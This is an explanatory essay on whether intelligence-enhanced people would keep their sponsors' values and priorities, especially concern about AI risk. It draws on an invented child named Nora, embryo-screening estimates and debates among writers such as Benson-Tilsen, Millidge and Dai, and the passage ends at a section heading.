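# Would cognitively enhanced people keep the values and ideas of those who sponsored them?

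## What the question asks and why it is asked now

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that makes a person, living or not yet born, more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous doubt that anyone now alive can work out in time how to make it safe, and they hope that enhanced people could. Their hope depends on the enhanced people caring about the same problem as their sponsors and judging the evidence on it in a similar way.

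In this invented example, a couple who believe that advanced AI may well kill everyone go through IVF in 2026, pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, and implant the top one. They hope the child will work on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. The example assumes that the selection works far better than any present method, and that their daughter Nora becomes one of the most capable people of her generation. In 2052 she is twenty-five and has a doctorate in mathematics, and alignment is still unsolved. She has offers from an alignment group, an AI company and a malaria institute, and she also plays the cello well. What would her parents need to have passed on for her to join the alignment group?

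### Four things Nora might inherit

The most basic is ordinary human concern, which means caring whether people suffer or die, loving particular people, and wanting there to be a future with people in it. These are values in the strict sense, things a person cares about for their own sake. Priorities, which are narrower, are the problems a person thinks most deserve effort, given their values and beliefs. Nora's parents make AI their top priority, while many of their neighbours, who love their children just as much, have never considered it a priority.

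She might also take on her parents' standards of reasoning. These determine what she counts as good evidence, how far she trusts an argument that nobody can yet test, when she defers to experts, and whether she will act on a small chance of a very bad outcome. Apart from these standards, her parents hold conclusions that they regard as settled, for instance that a machine much more intelligent than people would not share human aims by default. A group's standards and its settled conclusions together make up its epistemic commitments. A child hears both at the dinner table, so the two are easy to confuse.

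But Nora could keep her parents' standards of reasoning and still reject their conclusion. Suppose she does everything they taught her: she looks for the best case against her own view, puts numbers on her doubts and changes her mind in public. She ends up thinking the danger from AI is small, and she goes to work on malaria. She reasons exactly as her parents hoped she would, but they have lost a recruit for work on AI risk.

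Or she still agrees that AI could kill everyone, but no longer makes preventing it her priority. She thinks that one more mathematician will make no difference, so she takes up the cello full time.

She could also keep the conclusion and the priority without the standards. She would then join the alignment group because everyone she grew up with said the work mattered. Her parents would be delighted, but she would not notice if the evidence turned against the conclusion. In a field with few agreed methods, a researcher who cannot tell a good argument from a familiar one contributes little beyond hours of work.

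The worst case for Nora's parents is that she loses only their concern for humanity. She agrees that AI will probably replace humanity and weighs the evidence as they do, but she does not regret the prospect. She joins the AI company to do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. She could also take that job with all her concerns intact, if she had decided that a careful developer should build powerful AI before a careless one does. Her parents could not tell from her job alone which of their values or ideas she had abandoned.

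A sponsoring movement is a larger version of the couple. It pays for, promotes or uses enhancement in the hope that the enhanced people will advance its aims. The same four things can diverge across a cohort, in different ways for different people.

### Value drift and correction

Sponsors who lose someone like Nora will be tempted to say that her values drifted. A change in values is drift only if the earlier person or group would not endorse it, even after hearing the reasons for it. If the later person changed their mind for reasons the earlier one would accept, the change is a correction.

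A change in Nora's values counts as correction if her parents would agree with it after a fair hearing, and as drift if they would reject it, whatever the size of the change. Suppose she comes to think that the suffering of farmed animals matters a great deal. This is correction if her parents, who eat meat, hear her out and admit that she is right, even if they doubt they will change their habits. Now suppose that after ten years among very able friends she comes to feel that people of ordinary ability hardly count. This is drift if her parents hear her out, understand every step of her reasoning, and are appalled.

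The test works fairly well between people of equal intelligence. It is less reliable between Nora and her parents, because they may hear her reasons without being able to follow them. If her argument runs to three hundred pages of new philosophy, they may reject it only because they got lost. They may also accept a weak argument, because a much cleverer person can make it sound strong. One could instead ask what the parents would say if they were as intelligent as Nora and otherwise unchanged. But this assumes that a person can become that much more intelligent without changing in other ways, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

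Many departures are neither drift nor correction. If Nora leaves alignment because she is tired of it, her priorities have changed, though her values may be the same. If she plainly misreads the evidence, she has made an error, and her parents would call it that. Sponsors who call every departure drift are assuming that nobody could leave them for a good reason.

### The link with AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They have named enhancing human intelligence as one of the more hopeful ways to use the time a halt would provide. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is part of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a group that promotes reprogenetics (technology that lets parents choose among or alter the genomes of their future children). In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*,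 Benson-Tilsen (2024) goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares and says that enhancement is the only way forward, because humans alive now cannot work out how to make advanced AI turn out well.

He defines strong enhancement as a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, or two to three standard deviations, which would take an average person to the level of a genius. The 2024 essay goes further and calls for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births.

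Two of Benson-Tilsen's later assumptions bear on whether enhanced people would inherit their sponsors' values. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA is human intelligence amplification), he excludes kindness, determination and conscientiousness from his definition of intelligence, and says that in practice the target is IQ because it is easy to measure. The method would therefore aim to improve ability but not character. He also assumes that enhancement will be open to everybody, since he thinks restricting it to people of good character is both infeasible and ethically fraught. Most enhanced children would then grow up in homes with no interest in AI alignment. Nora's parents, who raised her for eighteen years, are close to the best case for a sponsor.

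### Routes to enhancement

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs and reads the genome of each embryo. A company then computes a polygenic score, a number that predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents have the highest-scoring embryo implanted. Nobody alters any DNA, so the couple can only choose among the embryos they have produced.

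Germline editing removes that limit. It changes the genome of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, so that the change reaches every cell of the child. Benson-Tilsen groups it with methods that recombine and select chromosomes in the laboratory, and expects the most from this group. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least a third. From this he estimates that a genome built to score ten standard deviations above average would raise IQ by more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points. This assumes that genetic effects keep adding up in genomes far outside the range found in living people. A cell also carries chemical marks that control which genes it uses, and the main obstacle he names is that nobody fully knows how to give an engineered cell the marks it needs to grow into a healthy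 baby.

Gene editing in adults would put the same variants into their brain cells. Getting the editing tools into those cells is difficult, the tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effects before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations.

Brain interfaces use electrodes to read from neurons and write to them. Benson-Tilsen expects little from connecting a brain to a computer, because nobody knows what program would help a brain think. He thinks connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, is more promising. In 2024, he put the number of connections that implants offered at fewer than 10,000 and said a large effect would probably need more than a million. He also said the electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.

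Brain emulation would involve scanning a brain, simulating it on a computer and then improving the simulation. It is the most speculative of the five, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it carries the greatest danger of altered values.

Only embryo selection is on sale in late 2026, and nobody has publicly shown that any of the other four makes a person more intelligent. This affects what "keeping" values means. An adult who has an implant or an edit already has values, and the worry is that the procedure might change them. An embryo has none yet, so everything Nora ends up caring about will develop later, under the influence of her genes, her upbringing and the world she grows up in.

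### What embryo screening offers in late 2026

Two companies lead embryo screening for intelligence. Nucleus Genomics sequences up to 20 embryos for $8,999, according to NDTV's *Controversy erupts as US startup offers opportunity to genetically optimise future babies*. Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. At its launch, Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions.

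In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new model and advertised 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that number is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Turley and colleagues (2021) had already warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* against judging embryo selection by pairs of extreme embryos. Since no couple plans to implant the worst embryo, the measure that matters to a customer is the expected gain, the difference between the top-scoring embryo and one picked at random. In its own white paper, Nucleus claims an expected gain of about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

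Independent estimates are lower. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from real genomic data and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. They assumed five embryos, the typical yield of one IVF cycle, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains, and expected the gain to grow as polygenic scores improved. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in his newsletter The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimated a gain of 6 points if parents had ten embryos and the best score that common genetic variants would ever allow. He compares this with the average difference of 8 points between one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart.

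These figures disagree less than they seem to, because one formula comes close to all of them:

expected gain ≈ 15 × eₙ × √(R² / 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, and the formula halves it because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the population. The term eₙ is the expected distance above average, in standard deviations, of the best of n random draws, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With ten embryos, Gusev's ceiling of 14 percent gives a gain of 6 points, and the 19 percent that Nucleus claims gives 7. So the dispute is over the 19 percent, which Nucleus adjusted upward to allow for noise in the test it used. Gusev's 14 percent appears not to be adjusted this way, which may account for some of the difference.

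Academic scores fall short of both. The score in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a study from December 2025, explains 12 percent of the variance in general ability at age 25. Using it to choose among five embryos would gain about 4 points. The gain would be smaller in the clinic, because some of a score's predictive power across a population can come from differences between families, and embryos from one couple share a family. Lin, Procopio and colleagues found in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* that about half of the predictive power came from such differences. Without that half, the gain is nearer 3 points. A fair independent estimate for a handful of embryos is therefore roughly 2.5 to 5 points, and less for couples of non-European ancestry, for whom the scores work considerably worse.

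That is an average over many couples, and any one child may differ greatly from it. When the Carmi group looked at families with ten children on average, the child with the top score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of them, and height is easier to predict than IQ. Freedom Bunker reports that the advertising industry's watchdog has recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest, and that Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time".

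Even by Nucleus's figures, the gain is less than a quarter of the smallest gain that counts as strong enhancement. More embryos do not close the gap, because eₙ grows very slowly. By the formula, a couple using Nucleus's score would need something like ten billion embryos to gain 30 points. A real Nora, conceived in 2026 by the methods on sale, would probably be only a little brighter than her siblings, a difference her parents might never notice.

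There will therefore be no strongly enhanced adults until germline engineering works and the first children born through it grow up. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion the technique could plausibly be ready in five or ten years. Even if it took only five, the first strongly enhanced people would be twenty-five and choosing their work in the late 2050s. Benson-Tilsen gives a substantial probability to dangerous AI arriving within ten years, and also to its taking many decades. The plan can help only if dangerous AI takes decades or a halt to AI development holds.

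## The case that enhanced people would keep human values and reach the same conclusions

Nora's parents have two reasons to hope she will share their values and conclusions even if she doesn't accept what they teach her. She will have a human brain, so she should care about people much as her parents do. And if AI really is dangerous, someone as able as Nora should see it without anyone telling her.

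### Shared construction

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers who cannot solve alignment themselves must hand it to something smarter. They think an AI capable of solving it would also be capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its solution was safe. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us. So they see no major "human alignment" problem, at least for people who are only modestly smarter.

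They do expect the ordinary difficulties of getting one group of people to act faithfully for everyone else. They think these are manageable if the people being enhanced are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They call it reasonable to worry about a power grab. All of this assumes the halt to AI development that they call for.

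These conditions would suit an adult volunteer. An institution could pick someone with a long record of kindness, raise her intelligence a little, and stop if she began to change. But Benson-Tilsen expects the most from methods that work before birth. An embryo has no record of kindness, and it gets the whole enhancement at once. The institution could still wait until the enhanced children grew up and hire the altruistic ones, though it would have no control over the others.

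*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* puts the argument more generally. It assumes that small changes in how a being is made tend to produce small changes in its values. People who grow up in present societies have pretty good values, so somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies should too. The essay compares this to archery. Our idea of good values comes largely from what humans have valued, so we have drawn the target around arrows that had already landed, and similar arrows shot in a similar way should land near them.

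How much comfort this gives depends on how large the modification is. The genetic change may be small, because the variants that raise intelligence have long existed in ordinary people, and a strongly enhanced child would carry an unusual number of them. The change in ability could be small or enormous. Strong enhancement would take an average person to an IQ somewhere between 130 and 150, and millions of people are already in that range. They fall in love, quarrel with their siblings and grieve for their parents, so there is plenty of observation to support the claim that people at that level share ordinary human motives.

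Benson-Tilsen hopes many people will reach a one-in-a-trillion level of ability, but only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there is nobody at that level to observe. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. So the evidence for shared motives is strongest among people who probably aren't able enough to solve alignment, and it runs out at about the level of ability that might be enough.

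### Should people who fear superhuman machines fear superhuman humans?

Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, thinks people should fear enhanced humans more than AI. He says we can still hope that selfish drives never appear in AI, but we know that they appear in humans. People want power and status, clever sociopaths plan elaborate betrayals, and great wealth or power tends to corrupt those who get it.

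Humans are also harder to correct than AIs. A developer can pause an AI, return it to an earlier state, read some of its internal workings and retrain it, but nobody can do this to a person. A developer can also copy an AI once it is aligned, whereas every enhanced child is a new case. Sponsors might try to choose genes for good character as well as intelligence, but to do so reliably they would need to know what those genes do in people of extreme ability, and there are no such people to study. An experiment would take about twenty years. Millidge concludes that if people cannot align machines they designed and can inspect, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

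That would follow if both kinds of mind started equally far from good values. According to the shared-construction argument, they do not. A mother has no access to her son's neurons and cannot restore him to an earlier state, but he very probably will not kill her. The tools Millidge lists matter most when a mind starts out badly wrong. His comparison therefore shows that an enhanced person who turned out badly would be hard to correct, but not how many would turn out badly.

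He asks whether society would execute, imprison for life, or try to brainwash a tenth of a cohort if they were brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* thinks a tenth is too high and finds one in a hundred tolerable, because the other ninety-nine could deal with the psychopath, who would also want to survive the arrival of AI. This seems right if the enhanced are numerous and spread across many families and countries, but one sociopath would be a serious problem if ten of them ran the world's only alignment project.

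The objection also has a more philosophical form. Some people fear AI because they think value is fragile, meaning that a powerful mind with even slightly wrong aims would produce a future worth almost nothing. In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, lukstafi recounts that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how similar human hearts are to one another if value is this fragile. Even two decent people differ slightly in what they want, so anyone who thinks slight differences would be disastrous in a machine needs to explain why they would be harmless in a person with comparable power.

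*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* answers that ordinary births already fill the world with people who do not share our values, and hardly anyone thinks this makes us worse off. But an ordinary newborn will grow up about as capable as everyone else and can't override them, while an enhanced cohort might be able to. The fear of enhanced people with different values should therefore grow with the gap in ability and shrink as more people share the enhancement. It is negligible for someone with an IQ of 145, but I don't see how anyone who believes value is fragile could dismiss it for a handful of people far smarter than von Neumann.

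### What a human brain secures

Nora shares her basic biology with other people, so she will very likely love particular people, feel distress at suffering in front of her, want friends and fear death. Her parents can recognise these motives even when she acts on them in ways they dislike. She will also need the same air, food and temperature as everyone else, so she has a selfish reason, which a machine might lack, to keep the planet habitable.

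People also have long experience of raising children. Parents know much about what neglect and cruelty do to a child, and voters and politicians have better intuitions about a million Einsteins than about a million AIs. Each generation takes decades, which gives governments time to react. But most experience of raising children comes from those who were no more able than the adults around them. Millidge adds that children often recognise what an authority teaches as propaganda and learn the opposite. A very able child would probably recognise it sooner.

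None of this gives Nora any particular priorities. Her parents' neighbours have the same kind of brain and have never thought about AI. Nor does it give her good character, since torturers have human brains too. Most cruelty does not require an unusual person. A comment on *Biological superintelligence* gives the example of factory farming, which people of ordinary intelligence invented and people with ordinary empathy pay for every week. The same emotional capacities let a person care intensely about some creatures and ignore others.

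Millidge also argues that the moral values people most want to pass on are mainly cultural, learned through language and teaching. If so, a human brain gives Nora the capacity to acquire her parents' morality, but whether she acquires it depends on her upbringing and her society. Defenders of shared construction can accept much of this, because they expect enhanced people to grow up in existing families and institutions. But the case that she would keep human values then depends largely on her surroundings, and less on her brain.

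Some defenders would also settle for less than a sponsor wants. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* describes a scenario in which enhanced humans set up their own state and kill everybody else. The essay calls this very bad but considers it important that the future would still be human. That would not console Nora's parents, who wanted to save the people now alive.

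### Convergence through understanding

Benson-Tilsen gives the second reason for hope in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where he responds to the worry that more clever people would mean more people building dangerous AI. He replies that having smarter people lead that research might even help. Most of its present leaders do not want everyone to die, and they would stop wanting to do the work if they understood that it would kill them. Intelligence makes such consequences easier to work out. Someone who has played with exponentials since childhood sees the first thousand cases of a pandemic and knows at once to be afraid, and how soon. He thinks a sufficiently able researcher would similarly grasp how many different values a machine could have and how quickly it could improve itself, and realise that nobody could control it.

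This argument works even if Nora doesn't share her parents' priorities or love humanity, as long as she wants to stay alive. But it depends on demanding assumptions about the world: that the sponsors' conclusion is true, that the evidence for it is available, that greater ability corrects errors faster than it produces excuses, and that belief leads to action.

Benson-Tilsen assumes the first of these. If AI is much less dangerous than he thinks, the same process would lead able people to disagree with him, and Nora's move to the malaria institute would be an example of convergence working properly. So sponsors cannot count the agreement they expect from enhanced people as evidence for their view today.

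The evidence may be harder to get than the pandemic example suggests. A pandemic produces case counts, which anyone who can extend a curve can project. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen himself says that the most important alignment problems mostly show up only in actual AGI (AI with fully general intelligence), so experiments on present systems reveal little about them. An able person would have to settle the question largely by argument. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein reached general relativity mainly by thinking, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. But Einstein had a precise earlier theory to repair, and astronomers could check his predictions within a few years. It is hard to say what the equivalents would be for a machine that nobody has built. Millidge and Benson-Tilsen have both thought hard about alignment, and they disagree about whether AI or enhanced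 humans would be harder to align. They might agree if they each had another forty IQ points, but nothing in their dispute shows that they would.

### Can intelligent people still fool themselves?

Benson-Tilsen uses the name Sinclair's Razor for the obvious worry that people's pay can distort their judgment. The name comes from the novelist Upton Sinclair, who remarked that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. For example, a talented, highly paid AI researcher can produce persuasive reasons to continue their work.

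Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but replies that self-deception comes in degrees and that other forces counteract it. People find it fairly easy to stop worrying about something abstract or twenty years away, but much harder when it is concrete and near. Hardly anyone jumps off a roof believing they can fly. What counts as concrete also depends on what a person understands. Suppose a nurse is about to draw your blood with a needle just used on someone with HIV. The virus is invisible and the illness would come years later, but you would pull your arm away at once because you understand how infection works. Benson-Tilsen thinks a sufficiently able researcher would feel the danger of AI in much the same way.

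The needle example supports half of his case, that understanding can make a remote danger feel immediate. But people of every level of intelligence fear that needle because many others died of AIDS and doctors told everyone why. They didn't have to work out the danger alone, and nobody was offering them a fortune to accept the needle. With AI, Nora might have to use reasoning to see the danger as vividly, before any comparable deaths and against her financial interest.

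Wei Dai (2025), in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, gives a reason to doubt that intelligence alone would lead people to the right conclusions. Dai, who published an early design for a digital currency in 1998 and argued for pausing AI development as early as 2004, puts his own IQ at about 135 or somewhat higher and says that cryptography was full of people much smarter than he was. He thinks he saw some things decades early because he distrusted his own ideas and had no employer to please. He learned that distrust from cryptography, where other people quickly find the holes in a bad design. He suspects that overconfidence and institutional pressure can delay an important conclusion by years or decades, even in people with much higher IQs, and that genetic enhancement may therefore be insufficient by itself. This is one man's account of his own success, and it depends on his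 conclusions having been right. Still, it describes how very able people could judge poorly for reasons unrelated to bad values.

A reply to Dai's essay argues that intelligence can partly make up for a lack of other traits, and that a larger number of very intelligent people would include more who also have those traits. For example, if 10,000 people were enhanced and one in a hundred had Dai's self-doubt and independence, there would be a hundred such people where there might otherwise have been none at that level of ability. The other 9,900 would be equally intelligent but more prone to the errors he describes.

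Yudkowsky and Soares express a stronger hope, that people a step or two beyond Einstein "might begin to" notice themselves rationalising and correct for it, until they no longer expected a clever idea to work when it would not. That would answer Dai's worry, but no one can yet check whether people at that level of ability would do this.

### From belief to action

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that if intelligence led people to the sponsors' conclusion and then to work on it, some sign of this should already be visible. Yet by the commenter's estimate, almost none of the roughly six or seven million people with an IQ above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. The commenter's first estimate was about 11 million people, lowered after others objected, but the change hardly affects the point.

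The test counts jobs, so it doesn't distinguish disbelief from inaction. Some of those millions may agree that AI is dangerous but think, like Nora with her cello, that they would make no difference. Many have probably never examined the arguments. The failure of people at 145 to converge is also weak evidence about people at 190. But it does count against any version of the argument in which strongly enhancing an average person would be enough, since that person would end up at roughly 145.

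Benson-Tilsen's version requires only that AI researchers stop, which is less than a career change. A researcher who is certain that any such AI would kill everyone can easily justify stopping, since winning the race means dying. But suppose she is less certain. She thinks, to use invented numbers, that a careful company's AI would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and a careless company's a 40 percent chance, and that one of them will succeed first. She may then join the careful company to save lives, and so do capabilities research even though she sees the danger and wants to live. Researchers who agree about the danger will therefore agree on stopping only if they think disaster is close to certain, or if they believe that everyone else can stop too.

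Benson-Tilsen also makes an argument that does not require everyone to see the danger. Capabilities researchers can now dismiss warnings by telling themselves that the critics are less able or know less about AI. They could not do so if a large number of people who were plainly smarter and better informed nearly all said that AGI must not be built, and their morale and recruiting would suffer. This seems psychologically plausible, but the same pressure would work equally well if the smarter people were wrong, or if they nearly all said that AI was safe. It therefore helps the sponsors only if the enhanced people have already converged on the right answer.

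### Does intelligence lead to moral truth?

In the arguments so far, greater intelligence changes only what people believe about the world and, through those beliefs, what they choose to do. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that it would also improve what people care about for its own sake.

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, traces the dispute to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the view it takes from Hume, learning more about the world tells you how to satisfy your desires but should not change them. Kantians, as the essay describes them, hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings would ultimately converge. A reader's comment corrects the account of Hume by pointing out that, even for him, if you want to drink a glass of gin and learn that it contains petrol, you stop wanting to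 drink it. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen's argument, the researcher who wants cures and wealth needs no moral insight to stop wanting the machine, because he learns that it would kill him before he got them.

*The case for radically enhancing humanity* applies the idea of moral improvement to fanatics. Apocalyptic terrorists divide humanity into the saved and the damned, partly because they fail to understand the people on the other side. If enhancement improved their understanding, it might weaken their wish to kill. This could work where hatred comes from misunderstanding, but the argument gives no reason to expect a change in someone who understands his victims and enjoys hurting them.

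The main opposing idea is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its final goal. Bostrom argues that an agent of any intelligence could have such a goal if some of its standing desires were strong enough to override everything else.

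*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that imagining such a machine proves little, and that the real question is whether an agent vastly smarter than von Neumann would work out that some things are not worth doing. The philosophers Müller and Cannon similarly argue that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, which suggests that a superintelligence could too. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis against them. A follower of Hume could also reply that people judge a goal by other things they care about, so a person who cares about nobody could reconsider their goals and find nothing to object to.

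The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people often assume. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together from the claim that they are likely to, and from the much stronger claim that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. Bostrom's arguments support the first claim, so we can't infer that Nora will be good because she is brilliant. But they don't show how likely she is to be good, which for a human depends mostly on the motives she starts with. Bostrom himself allowed that a member of an intelligent social species might have motives related to cooperation.

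Intelligence might also change goals without improving them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes a view it attributes to Land, in which an agent expresses its goals in its own concepts, so the goals shift as the concepts do. In this view, goals shift towards self-preservation, resources and greater capability, because agents that seek these things tend to prevail. If so, Nora might move away from her parents' morality without finding a truer one.

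The hope for moral truth is also hard to reconcile with the hope for shared construction. If Hume is right, greater intelligence should not change Nora's basic attachments, which is what her parents want, but it also won't make an enhanced person who starts out cruel any kinder. If the Kantians are right, the cruel person may improve, but Nora's attachments could change too. She might conclude, for reasons her parents cannot follow, that their deepest concerns were a mistake.

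## The case that enhanced people would go their own way

Nora could leave her parents' cause without adopting a new morality, simply because she preferred other work or accepted a very large salary. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by Benson-Tilsen, lists reasons why enhancement might make AI more dangerous, and many of them are ways in which enhanced people could turn out differently from what their sponsors hoped. He favours enhancement and compiled the list to look for anything that could plausibly convince him he was wrong. He says that many of the items are untrue or badly emphasised as stated, but that some give him pause.

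### Puzzles, money and status

Benson-Tilsen suggests that very able people may be most interested in ambitious technical work that is full of puzzles and that they can do at a computer without much help. AI research fits this description well, especially its theoretical side. Training a large model takes a data centre, which a government can find and regulate, but a theorist needs only an ordinary computer and some people to talk to. So if able people tend to like puzzles, an enhanced cohort would send an unusual number of people into theoretical capabilities research, where regulators would struggle to notice them. His evidence is that able people already go into this research. But alignment is full of puzzles too, so liking puzzles wouldn't by itself determine which kind of research Nora would choose.

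Money and status could draw enhanced people away from their sponsors' values. Enhanced children would grow up hearing warnings about AI, but they would also hear how much AI companies pay. Benson-Tilsen observes that people have kept entering the field despite years of warnings, and he expects AI companies to be better than most employers at finding and recruiting enhanced people. If the argument from shared construction is right and Nora has ordinary human motives, those include the wish to be rich and admired.

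He thinks that incentives could affect her values as well as her choice of job. Society does little to reward work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone. A person who sees that few others are working for the long term has less reason to do so, because such work usually succeeds only if many people join in. If she also sees fraud go unpunished, she may stop expecting the future to be good, and losing it will seem less terrible and the salary more tempting.

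Benson-Tilsen's main reply is in the companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He suspects that some able children end up in AI because their upbringing hurt them. School bored them, other children bullied them, and they noticed that the adults around them only pretended to follow the rules. Some lose faith in society and look for a way to overturn it by themselves. Others lack friends who can keep up with them, so they come to prefer powerful projects that need nobody's permission or help. Building an AI looks very attractive compared with the other things a person can do alone. If there were many very able children, they would have one another, and he hopes they would be happier "doing science together rather than trying to build a scientist". He calls this speculative, and says that for all he knows the share of smart children harmed in this way could be 4 percent or 40.

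The reply is plausible for people who go into AI because they are lonely or angry, but it hardly applies to those who like the puzzles or want the money. It is also weakest at the beginning, when the first enhanced children would be few and scattered and would go to schools that had never taught anyone like them.

Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to make society richer and calmer. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and making housing cheap, people would have less reason to risk building a machine to do the same things, and a researcher would find it harder to justify working on one. But much of that wealth would come after the first cohort had chosen their careers, and a company could still offer Nora a fortune.

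His most general reply is that if society reliably turns clever people towards dangerous work, that is a serious problem, and solving it probably takes more brainpower. He even doubts the sincerity of critics who raise the objection and then don't work on the problem. He may be right that the problem is hard, but sponsors would be relying on enhanced people to fix the incentives while those same incentives were pulling them away.

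### Persuasion made for ordinary minds

Parents, teachers and campaigners have learned what works on people of roughly their own ability. They know how to explain a danger, teach a child to be fair, and tell when someone is lying or overconfident. Benson-Tilsen worries that these skills would work less well on people whose ability is far outside the usual range. Society might fail to convince them that AI is dangerous, and to give them the sympathy and friendship that help most people become decent. They might also judge society by higher standards and decide that it is run so badly that it needs drastic change at once.

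Suppose Nora, at twelve, asks why her parents call AI companies reckless but pay for their products every month. Her parents give a vague answer that an ordinary child might accept, but Nora notices that it is vague and begins to wonder what else they haven't thought through.

This assumes that moral teaching only works if the teacher is about as clever as the pupil. That seems doubtful for pupils with IQs up to about 145, since many such people had less able parents and still grew up with ordinary consciences. Nobody knows whether it holds for people far above that level. If Benson-Tilsen is right that very able people would see the danger from AI unaided, then it matters less if others argue for that conclusion badly. Bad persuasion would still matter for Nora's concern for other people, because she can't work out that she ought to care about strangers the way she can work out how an epidemic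 will grow.

Benson-Tilsen's list also includes the possibility that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who wakes up with the strength of an adult, which would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Because the methods aim at IQ, they could similarly increase ability without wisdom. One commenter on the essay thinks wisdom may be easier to teach than other forms of intelligence, but points out that there is no test for it. According to a reply to another commenter, good parenting and a good intellectual culture for enhanced children would then be especially valuable.

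### Untypical parents, close cohorts and persecution

Because there are reasons to be cautious about enhancement, the first parents to use it may be people who tend to ignore such reasons. Benson-Tilsen lists overconfidence, dislike of regulation, excessive faith in technology and a readiness to enlist one's children in a cause. These parents' children might acquire the same traits through genes or upbringing, or might give in to pressure, and some would build reckless technology. If this is right, the effect should be greatest in the first cohort and fade as enhancement becomes common among typical parents.

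Nora's parents belong to this group. They trusted their own reasoning enough to do something that most of their neighbours found distasteful. If Nora inherits that willingness to go against others, she may go against her parents too. A sponsor can therefore pass on a trait that leads the child to reject the sponsor's ideas.

Benson-Tilsen proposes making enhancement available to everyone. When only a few people can get a powerful technology, a reckless minority may capture it, or the few who have it may become reckless. If everyone can get it, the majority also becomes more capable and can restrain people who behave dangerously.

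Another worry is that a large early cohort might become a close community whose members listen mainly to one another. They would tend to make the same mistakes and be less likely to catch them. Because they would be the cleverest people around, both they and everyone else might trust their judgment too much. An AI company could then try to recruit the whole group.

For example, suppose a thousand enhanced people each have a 30 percent chance of going into capabilities research (these numbers are invented). If they decide independently, about 300 will go, and the sponsors can plan for that. If they all copy one another, there is a 70 percent chance that nobody goes and a 30 percent chance that everybody does. The average is the same, but in the second case the sponsors could lose the entire cohort.

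This complicates the hope that able children would do better with more peers, because the friendships that protect Nora from loneliness could also create the closed community. Much would depend on whether the cohort also had close friends outside it. Benson-Tilsen expects children with enough peers to participate more in the wider human community, but a group that finds everyone else slow might participate less.

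The last of these worries is that people might persecute the enhanced, who might become selfish, nihilistic or reckless in response. Persecution can also tie people more closely to those who stand by them, so the sponsors might not lose any loyalty. If strangers spat at Nora in the street and only her parents' friends were kind to her, she might stay in the movement for life. But she might no longer care much whether the strangers survived, and their survival was supposed to be the movement's purpose.

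People who were not enhanced could change too. Benson-Tilsen suggests they might lose hope of influencing the future and gradually give up values they could no longer act on. Nora's parents might then be poor judges of whether she had drifted, because they would have drifted themselves.

### Every generation changes its values

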